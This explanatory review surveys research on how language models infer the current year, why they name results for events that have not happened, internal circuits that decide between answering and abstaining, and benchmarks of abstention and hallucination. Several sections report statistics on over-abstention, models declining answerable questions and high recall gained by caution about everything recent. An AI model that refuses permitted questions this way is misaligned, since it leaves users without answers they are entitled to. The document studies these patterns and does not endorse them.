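However, the base and SFT models received different prompts. The base models had to complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", which leave no natural place for "I don't know", while the SFT models received ordinary questions. This difference in format may explain part of the difference in how often they declined to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

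The study also counts every refusal the same way, so it is hard to say how many were over-abstention rather than useful caution. A model without a clock can't determine which Olympics is the most recent, so a bare answer might be wrong. But the model could still have named the latest one it had a record of and said that there might have been another since.

### The year a model states

A model can also be asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues call its answer the declarative current year. They measured it by giving a model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaging the years in its replies.

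Before SFT, the OLMo 2 models did not consistently give the same year. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After SFT, both models gave 2023 every time, which is also the most common year in the SFT examples. To check whether the two were connected, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller base model on altered examples. When they added a fixed number to every year, the model's stated year moved by almost exactly the same amount. When they removed all examples containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single year, but that year was 2021 and its average probability was only 19%.

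SFT examples therefore set the year a model states, while pretraining sets the year at which its tense changes. The two usually agree to within about a year, so a person testing the model wouldn't notice that they have different sources until someone tried to change the date.

### Attempts to move the year

A deployed model usually gets the date from its system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model on conversations that began with "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model output the new year correctly in 94.6% of these 351 cases. Its associative current year matched the new year in only six cases (1.7%) and stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

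The 1.7% figure belongs to one model with 1 billion weights, and some other models did better:

| Model (billions of weights) | Stated year matches the system prompt | Associative year matches the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7) | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8) | 57.0% | 0.3% |
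| Qwen3.5 (2) | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (27) | 100% | 53.3% |

In two of these models, the tense matched the system prompt more often than the stated year did. The scoring may partly explain this, because the stated year is an average over ten prompts and one reply with the wrong year can prevent a match. The largest Qwen model has the highest figure for tense, but the results don't rise steadily with size, and nobody has published the same test on a much larger model. It is too early to conclude that the system prompt can't change the tense a leading model uses.

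The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model, shifting all the years in each version's SFT examples by a different amount. All eight stated the target year to within a year, but the associative year matched the target only once, for 2029. It reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. For the four targets before 2020 it stopped at 2020, and for 2223 it was 2022. One possible reason it moved forward more easily than back is that pretraining text contains a great deal about 2005 in the past tense and very little about 2041 in any tense, so the SFT examples would have less to overcome when shifting the year forward.

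Weight editing changes selected weights directly instead of training the model on more text. One edit, targeting the link between years and tenses, brought the associative year to within six years of all eight targets, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023 as the current year. Another, targeting the statement "The current year is", set the stated year exactly but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. None of the three methods reliably changed both years.

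Much larger models have a related problem choosing between old and new facts. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 of them contained information about the merger, but 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in no more than 11% of their replies to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100% for some models.

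A date in the system prompt was less effective. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses with reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of replies. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The follow-up used single runs and wasn't part of the original plan, but it suggests that a model that has the date in its prompt and has learned the newer fact can still answer as if the date were earlier.

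Dates in the system prompt can also affect tests that have nothing to do with time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some dates made Meta's Llama models decline to answer or question the date. For the dates that lowered scores most, they did so in 11–52% of replies. Llama's standard prompt gives December 2023 as the model's cutoff immediately above today's date, so a date such as 1963 appears to place the present before the end of the training data. Four other model families have a similar line in their prompts and had no significant loss of accuracy.

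### Why the present can lag behind the cutoff

For eight of the 13 base models, the associative current year came before the cutoff year. The way text about a year builds up over time may explain this. People write about 2022 in the future tense before it begins, mostly in the present tense during it, and in the past tense afterwards. Training text that ends in December 2023 includes only one year of writing that looks back on 2022, and almost none that looks back on 2023. If most of the text comes from older pages, the present and future tenses can be more common than the past tense for a year that is already over.

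Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that old pages make up a large share of web collections. Their best evidence that this affects a model comes from Pythia, a set of models trained on a collection called the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. The ordinary Pythia models predicted Wikipedia articles from that month best. A second version of Pythia, trained with the repeated copies removed, showed no sharp peak at any one month, and its best match was earlier. The older copies thus had more influence when there were fewer copies of the recent articles.

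Leaving out a source doesn't necessarily remove its old text either. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites in it. A model trained on RefinedWeb best predicted the versions of articles from around January 2020, although the collection's text ran to early 2023.

The lag depends on the measure. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, whose cutoff is December 2023, the best-predicted Wikipedia versions date from September 2018, the tense changes in 2024, and the stated year after SFT is 2023. An old encyclopedia article can make the first figure years earlier with little effect on the other two. So a model that uses tense correctly or outputs the correct year won't necessarily use its most recent facts.

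The same delay appears in answers. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least about five times since 2000, and compared models' replies with the correct answer for each year. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, even though the prompts never mentioned a date. The researchers had chosen training questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, and they tested it on different questions. The model therefore already had much of the newer knowledge but had tended to give older answers.

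If a question such as "Who won the World Cup?" gives no year, this tendency could lead a model to name the winner of an earlier tournament. That answer would also report a past result, but the result would be out of date rather than invented.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models on text that stops a century ago, which makes it easier to see what happens around a cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from digitised library books. They gave it short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each followed by "This took place in" and the year, and measured how unexpected the text was, based on the probabilities the model assigned to it.

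Bits per byte, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability, averaged 1.24 for descriptions of events up to the 1913 cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. The rise began shortly before the cutoff. Most of the training text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so it probably included relatively little about the last few years it was meant to cover. Some of the later increase may also come from terms for modern events that didn't exist in 1913.

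Even this cutoff let some later text through. The model could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882. The library's records gave the starting date of the series, so later volumes passed the date filter.

They also asked the model whether it knew about each event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. After fine-tuning, it got at most 0.1% of the later events fully right. This shows that it knew little about them, but not whether it admitted this, because "I know of no such event" and an invented account both score zero. The study also didn't test verb tense, so it can't show whether the model would describe the 1920s as past or future.

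Talkie is a similar model with 13 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford report that its surprise at events also rises after the cutoff, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes answers in which a second world war is doubtful and the world of 2026 has steamships and railways. This is the opposite error to naming a winner too early, since the model treats a war that ended in 1945 as still in the future. These selected examples don't show how often the model makes this error, but they show that a model doesn't always put events in the past. When a question about a later event makes the future tense natural, the model can use that tense and still be wrong about the current date.

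## Inside the model: how the choice to answer or decline is made

Verb tense affects how a model words an answer, but the model must also answer rather than decline. The same calculation produces both kinds of reply. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers for each token, and after the last layer the model turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The model has answered if its reply starts with "Spain", and is probably about to decline if it starts with "Unfortunately".

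Researchers can read and change these numbers, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for tense, and see whether the reply changes. Such research has produced two accounts of how a model chooses to answer or decline. In the first, a chat model tends to decline unless it has learned enough about the name in the question. In the second, the model's earlier layers push towards answering, and the later layers often correct this too weakly.

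### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses to answer or decline. Anthropic introduced the work to general readers in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a substitute made of "features", units that each tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as sport or a first name. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt.

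One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku had no information about anyone of that name, so it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence without the chat format, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The map for the chat version suggests these steps:

1. The chat format activates features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that", whatever the question is.
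2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned a lot about the name, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, it also activates features for known names and known answers.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the known-answer features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' usual values, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found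 only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name without the fact

If a familiar name is enough to stop a model from declining, the model should sometimes answer a question about a well-known person even when it doesn't know the answer. The Anthropic researchers found such a case when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it declined. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers reduced these features enough, Haiku declined.

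This evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts, which the researchers chose because their method worked on them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals using a larger set of questions. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost entirely on known names or almost entirely on unknown ones, across all four types. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

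Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which has 2 billion weights. The model then declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this signal, it declined far less often. Because the features came from the base model, the researchers suggest that fine-tuning used a signal pretraining had already created. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

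The behaviour reported in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a test of how well models recognise names, fits this account. Models often replied "unknown" for little-known names and almost never did for famous ones. However, some models never declined and produced a confident biography for every name, so not every chat model declines by default.

### How much the familiarity signal explains

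A large artificial change can affect a reply even if the model doesn't normally rely on the signal. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this for the two Gemma features that Ferrando and colleagues had identified. When they repeated the strong edit on 400 questions about unknown names, the share that Gemma declined rose from 33% to 79%. That edit pushes the feature well above any value it has on ordinary questions. When they instead set the feature to a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

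Another experiment paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined the unknown-name questions 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown-name question into its partner reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the same two steps reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

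Single features may be too narrow, so Che and Li also tested the average difference between the model's internal numbers for known and unknown names. The results differed by model:

| Model | Share of the gap reproduced by adding the "unknown" value | Share of the gap removed by taking it away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, this broader signal is nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model mostly still declines without it, perhaps because other parts carry the same information or compensate for its removal. Familiarity therefore seems to matter in both models, but the individual features that looked like a switch explain little of the ordinary difference between answering and declining.

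Detecting that a name is unknown doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer, and the signal can even work against declining. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction in a model's internal numbers perfectly separated real places from invented ones such as "Norlandia". But on questions about invented places, the same direction lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal.

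### The commit–abstain margin

The second account begins with a way to measure the choice before the model has written anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divided all tokens into two groups. Seventeen tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unknown", form the abstention set *A*. Every other token belongs to the commitment set *C*. The commit–abstain margin for a prompt *x* is:

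Δ(*x*) = highest score of any token in *C* − highest score of any token in *A*

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or above, and towards declining if it is negative. For example, if "Brazil" scores 14.0 and "Unfortunately" scores 11.5 (invented numbers), the margin is 2.5, and "Brazil" is about 12 times as likely as "Unfortunately" to be the first token.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets, half of them for training and half for testing. Across the ten models, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin that favoured answering. The average for each set, worked out from the results for individual models, was:

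| Question set | Unanswerable questions where the margin favoured answering | Answerable questions where it favoured declining |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ: general questions, including some about the future | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage that may lack the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue: questions that need several documents, one of which may be missing | 10% | 42% |

On KUQ, the share of unanswerable questions tipped towards answering ranged from 19% for the larger Qwen 3.5 model to 53% for the smaller Gemma 3 model. The appendices don't list results for questions about the future separately, so these figures can't show how the models handled events that had not yet happened.

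When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. The models could therefore rank questions fairly well by whether they had answers and still give a definite answer to many that had none.

For pending events, the margin counts "The tournament has not taken place yet" as an answer, just like "The winner was Brazil", because "The" isn't in the abstention set. "No one has won yet" also counts as an answer. "I" is in the abstention set, although a reply could begin "I believe Brazil won". Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin agreed with a pattern-based check of the full reply in 97.6% of cases, but this doesn't show how either method would classify "not yet" replies. They also tried a larger abstention set that included "The" when the next few words showed that the model was declining. This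 barely changed their results about the model's components, but they didn't report its effect on the 27%.

### An early push and a late correction

Each part of the model adds its output to the same running total, so the margin can be split into contributions from individual parts. These parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process the information at each token. Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate part a dial that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial up and, separately, pressure to turn every dial down.

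Parts whose dials stayed open under pressure to close were labelled "commitment-promoting", and those whose dials stayed closed under pressure to open were labelled "abstention-promoting". Together they form the commit–abstain circuit, which contained 2–12% of each model's parts.

On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or declined. When it declined, they then turned sharply towards declining. When it answered, the push towards answering kept growing until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that followed was too small. The commitment-promoting parts also tended to come earlier, and in all ten models they outnumbered the abstention-promoting parts over the first 60% of the layers.

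To test what these parts do, Nguyen and colleagues first removed each group:

- Without the abstention-promoting parts, 17.1% of all test questions switched from declining to answering, and 7.8% switched the other way.
- Without the commitment-promoting parts, 31.7% switched from declining to answering, and 3.4% switched the other way.

The second result is surprising because removing parts that promote answers should lead to fewer answers. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the separation did get much worse without them.

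This is partly because a label depends on whether a part helps to separate the two kinds of question, not just on which way it pushes. For example, a part might do nothing on answerable questions but push strongly towards declining on unanswerable ones. Training would keep its dial open, so it would be labelled commitment-promoting, even though removing it would lead to more answers. The paper's appendix gives the reverse case, a part that pushes towards answering on both kinds of question but is labelled abstention-promoting. The labels are therefore an unreliable guide to what an individual part does. The change in the margin across the layers is better evidence for a late correction, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

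Tripling the output of the parts that promote declining reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models would answer from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they would decline from 32% to 42%. Tripling the output of the parts that promote answering had roughly the opposite effects. At 1,000 times their normal output, the parts that promote answering nearly eliminated wrongful declining. When the parts that promote declining were amplified by the same amount, the models would still answer 26% of unanswerable questions.

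Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the parts of a model that promote abstention are too weak to guarantee that it declines to answer. The tripling results support a milder version of this conclusion, since stronger correction helped but also made the model abstain too often. Multiplying an output by 1,000 overwhelms almost everything else in the model, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions. Che and Li's results for the Gemma features are another reason to be cautious about such large changes.

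A small classifier trained on the contributions of the circuit's parts was better than the models themselves at judging whether to answer or decline. It was right on 92% of KUQ questions, compared with 71% for the sign of the margin. On SelfAware, a question set it wasn't trained on, the classifier scored 76% and the margin 67%. The models' internal numbers therefore contain useful information that their replies don't fully reflect, but some of the gain on KUQ may come from patterns specific to that set.

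Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. They also say that the margin only partly captures what happens once a model starts writing, that their token list may miss some ways of declining, and that the circuit describes groups of parts rather than the full role of each part.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which gives them more opportunity to detect that a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on unsolvable maths problems, including one that used an undefined operation. The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases, they either invented the missing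 details or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models. They also interrupted the reasoning to ask for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning until the limit, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions.

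The paper concludes that the models recognise the flaw but are biased towards answering. The interruptions support this better than the classifier does, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. In another test, the models gave many correct explanations when asked why a problem was unsolvable, but this is weaker evidence because the question revealed that the problem had no solution.

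These findings may not extend to pending events. A model can spot an undefined operation by reading the problem carefully, but whether "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" has an answer yet depends on today's date, which isn't in the question.

### Could a coming tournament trigger the familiarity signal?

The Karpathy example suggests one way a model might name a winner before a tournament has been played. Previews may make the 2026 World Cup familiar enough to activate the same signals as a finished tournament, even though the model has no record of a result. If those signals keep the model from declining to answer, it could name a plausible team, just as Haiku named a plausible paper.

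None of the experiments above tested this hypothesis on scheduled events. The closest test, by Ferrando and colleagues, used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. As expected, the unknown-name features were more active on these titles and the known-name features were less active. But this result may not extend to events like the World Cup, because new song titles are usually unfamiliar, while the World Cup is well known years before it is played.

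There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Haiku had features for known answers as well as known names, and a model might learn to distinguish the two for events that have no result yet. The small effects that Che and Li found suggest that a single familiarity feature would explain little. The past tense in "Who won?" could also lead a model to name a team even if familiarity played no part, so an invented winner wouldn't by itself confirm the hypothesis.

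An experiment could separate these explanations by asking "Who won?" about four groups of events. For a model whose training text ends in 2024, they might be:

| Event | Familiar name | Result in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 World Cup | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 World Cup | Yes | No |
| Small local tournament held in 2022 | No | Little or none |
| Invented tournament dated 2026 | No | No |

Each group would need many events, and the researchers should check that the model knows when the real future events are due. If the signal reflects familiarity, its value for the 2026 World Cup should be close to its value for the 2022 one. If it reflects whether the model has the answer, the 2026 value should be closer to those for the two unfamiliar tournaments.

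The researchers could then use Che and Li's method of copying natural values between questions to copy the signal from the question about the invented 2026 tournament into the one about the 2026 World Cup. Both questions contain the same year, so the digits couldn't explain a change in the reply. If the model then named a winner less often, that would show it had been relying on the signal. Copying in the other direction would test whether familiarity is enough to make the model name a winner for a tournament that doesn't exist. It would be worth copying both the single features and the broader difference between known and unknown names, since these gave different results in Che and Li's tests.

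The researchers would have to read whole replies and count named winners, predictions, "not yet" and "I have no record" separately. They should also run each question with and without a date in the prompt that falls before the event. If a model named a winner despite such a date, but stopped when the familiarity signal was reduced to a value that occurs naturally for unknown names, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If reducing the signal made no difference, the wording of the question would become a more likely explanation, although another part of the model could still be carrying the same information.

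## Tests that ask models about future and unknown events

Benchmarks measure how often models answer, decline to answer, or deny that something has happened, across thousands of questions. Some use questions that nobody can answer. Others use questions about events that a model probably has no record of, or events that it knows about but has been told to treat as still to come. They were mostly designed to measure other errors, so each covers only part of the problem of pending events.

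### Questions that are openly about the future

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test of this kind, called Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ). Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions with no definite answer and explained why each answer is unknown. The researchers matched these with 3,447 similar questions that have answers, taken from existing question sets. One of the six categories, "future unknown", contains 659 questions, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"

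Amayuelas and colleagues scored each model by checking whether its replies resembled a list of phrases that express uncertainty. They found the cut-off point at which the model mistook unknown questions for known ones as often as the reverse. At that point GPT-4 made each mistake about 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 27%, and the 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 45%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and because they combine all the question categories, they don't show how well the models handled questions about the future.

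The stock question is fairly easy because the words "will" and "in 10 years" show that the answer lies in the future. A model doesn't need the current date or any information about the stock market to identify this. In "Who won the 2026 World Cup?", only the year suggests that the event may not have happened yet, and the past tense implies that it has. A model could therefore do well on questions like the first and still name a winner in reply to the second.

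### Three categories for one tournament

KUQ later became part of a much larger collection. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. They sorted the questions into six categories, and three of these matter here:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer. One example is "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?"
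- **False premise:** the question takes something untrue for granted, such as that George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training text ended.

Questions about the World Cup could belong to any of the three categories. Before the final, "Who will win?" has an unknown answer and "Who won?" has a false premise. After the final, "Who won?" becomes a stale question.

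The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues give most of their results by category in charts, but they list the figures for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with its scores on a smaller version of the benchmark with 100 questions from each dataset.

| Category | A World Cup question that would fit | Recall, full benchmark | Recall, smaller version |
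|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who will win in 2030? | 79% | 83% |
| False premise | Who won in 2030? | 53% | 56% |
| Stale | Who won in 2026? (asked after the final) | 95% | 74% |

The model did worst on questions with false premises, failing to abstain on nearly half of them. This suggests that models might also fail to reject "Who won?" questions that come too early, but it doesn't show that they do, because a model could be good at rejecting one kind of question and bad at rejecting the other. Rejecting the Orwell question requires recalling who wrote a famous book, while rejecting a question about the 2030 winner requires comparing the tournament's date with today's date.

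The score for stale questions fell by 21 percentage points on the smaller version, so it seems to depend heavily on which questions are included and may be less reassuring than it looks. The way the benchmark decides which questions are stale is also a problem. Some of the questions come from FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the FreshQA answers of 28 October 2024 with those of 18 December 2024. They expected a model to abstain if the answer had changed and to answer if it hadn't.

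A model cannot know which answers changed during those seven weeks. Suppose its training text ends in December 2023 and a company appointed a new chief executive in March 2024. Both versions of FreshQA would give the new name, so the benchmark would treat the question as answerable and count declining to answer as over-abstention, even though the model has never seen the answer. The researchers used the same two dates for every model, so this problem is greatest for models with early cutoffs.

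The safest way for a model to get high recall on such questions is to decline every question whose answer often changes, or to attach a warning to every answer. In the FreshQA results, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often on questions they should have declined. This could mean that more capable models are overconfident, or that some models reached high recall by being cautious about everything recent.

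In one of the benchmark's printed examples, Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the highest average recall, correctly replied that the host of the 2050 Olympics "has not been determined yet". In another, OLMo 7B, one of the weaker models, was asked for the most recent president anywhere in the world who had run for re-election and lost. It named "President Hillary Clinton" and said she had run for re-election in 2016 and lost to Donald Trump. Clinton did lose to Trump that year, but she had never been president. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

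Model size made little difference. The average recall of Llama 3.1 was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. A system prompt that told models when to abstain did help, with little increase in over-abstention. The prompt gave December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but it also told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question mistaken assumptions. The researchers didn't test these instructions separately, so it's unclear how much the date contributed, if at all.

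All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to the models people use in late 2026.

### What the 24% drop compares

AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that training a model to reason reduces abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from two pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary model and a version of it trained further to reason.

| Ordinary model | Recall | Reasoning version | Recall |
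|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% |

The drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, which average 24. As a proportion of the original recall, they are 30% and 39%. Both reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the models they came from, so the extra training had not simply damaged them.

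Comparing a model with its own further-trained version is sound because both share the same architecture and pretraining, but the researchers also ran them differently. They stopped the reasoning models after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and forced them to give a final answer. For s1.1, they inserted the words "Final Answer:" before the reply. A model is less free to say "I don't know" after those words than in an ordinary chat reply, so the wording may account for some of the drop.

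OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that received no such treatment, had an average recall of 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI has not published a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that training lowered its recall.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the answer left out. When s1.1 was given the question "How many bolts in total does it take?", it wrote that it needed more context, that the question was probably about the Golden Gate Bridge, and that it had to recall the number. It then answered 1,000,000. A model asked about a final that hasn't been played yet could go wrong in the same way, by writing that it has no result and then reasoning its way to a likely one. This is a guess, because AbstentionBench doesn't give separate figures for the drop on questions about the future.

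### Events on either side of the cutoff

KUQ and AbstentionBench mainly measure how models handle questions that should not get a definite answer. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) instead asked about real events whose results were on record. They collected events dated from 2015 to April 2025 from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world as a whole. They then used another language model to write questions from news reports about these events. The set contains 23,446 questions, including translations.

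The nine models had cutoffs between 2023 and August 2024, and the researchers tested them in April 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but much lower for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused to answer far more often when asked about the later events. This is roughly what a developer would want, because it suggests that the models at least sometimes decline to answer when they lack information.

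It is harder to tell how well the models abstain, because the last period combines events from before and after each model's cutoff. GPT-4o, for example, has a cutoff of October 2023, so it could have learned about most of that year but not about 2024. The chart counts a refusal about January 2023, which may be over-abstention, together with a refusal about January 2025, which is the right response. Almeida and colleagues show that more recent training text helps. GPT-4.1, with a cutoff of mid-2024, led GPT-4o by 14 percentage points on the whole set but by only 2 points on events from before 2023.

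Sabiá-3, made by the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, often refused questions about events well before its 2023 cutoff, which lowered its overall score. Qwen 2 72B did something similar when the question was not in English. A reply such as "I have no information about that" can therefore depend on the language of the question or a general habit of caution, and not only on how recent the event is.

TiEBe is closer to the World Cup question than the other tests are, because its questions are in the past tense. The researchers prompted the question-writing model to use that tense and to avoid anything still in progress. But every event had already happened, so "not yet" was always wrong. The grader also marked every refusal as incorrect, which is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model that invented results for 2025 would get the same accuracy as one that replied that it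 had no record of them, and only the separate count of refusals would distinguish the two.

### Asking whether something exists

If models answer "Who won?" with a name because the question assumes that someone has won, they should invent fewer answers when a question doesn't make that assumption. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with things that don't exist. They created 62,411 new names by recombining parts of the names of real events, places, works and technical terms. These include 4,488 sports events and 3,567 elections, such as the "Polish Amarante municipal election". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text.

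Six small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, answered several kinds of question about each invented name. They gave an answer instead of abstaining 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing means or refers to, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. The models were about twice as likely to go along with an invented name when the wording implied that the thing existed.

The questions closest to "Who won?" are those about dates. For events, Jung and Gonen used wordings such as "When did the event take place?", which assumes that the event has happened. The matching questions about existence included "Do you know if the event has actually happened?" On a sample of 1,200 invented names, nearly all of them events, the rates at which models failed to abstain were:

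| Model | Asked whether it exists or happened | Asked when |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% |

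Nine of the ten models did worse when the question assumed that the event had taken place, but the drop was 4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51 for GPT-OSS with low reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B did better. For invented technical terms, only five of the ten models did worse on questions about dates than on questions about existence. The averages of 33.4% and 16.2% don't show these differences, and Gemma 3 accounts for a large part of both averages.

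GPT-OSS did better on dates with more reasoning, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning always makes models less likely to abstain. However, with medium reasoning it often ran out of space before giving an answer, and the table leaves out those questions, which may have been the ones it would have got wrong.

The two kinds of question also differ in their wording and in the type of answer they require. "Has it actually happened?" can be answered with yes or no, and the word "actually" suggests that the answer may be no, whereas "When did it take place?" requires a date. A model might avoid inventing dates simply because they are specific, which could explain the Llama result. Jung and Gonen suggest a similar explanation for why questions about meaning, which allow almost any plausible answer, led to more invention than questions about dates.

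Some replies that abstained still contained errors. The researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found specific claims about related subjects in 23 of them, and 11 contained something false or made up. A model that says it has no record of a 2026 winner could likewise misstate the date of the final or the result of the previous tournament.

### "Who won?" and "Has it been held?"

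The PhantomBench results make it plausible that "Has the 2026 World Cup been held?" would produce fewer invented results than "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" The direction of the effect may carry over better than its size, because the World Cup is much more familiar to the model than an invented election. If familiarity makes a model less likely to decline, a question in the past tense could lead to more invented results for a real tournament than for an invented one. However, the model may have read the tournament's dates in previews, which would help it reject the assumption that the tournament has already been held.

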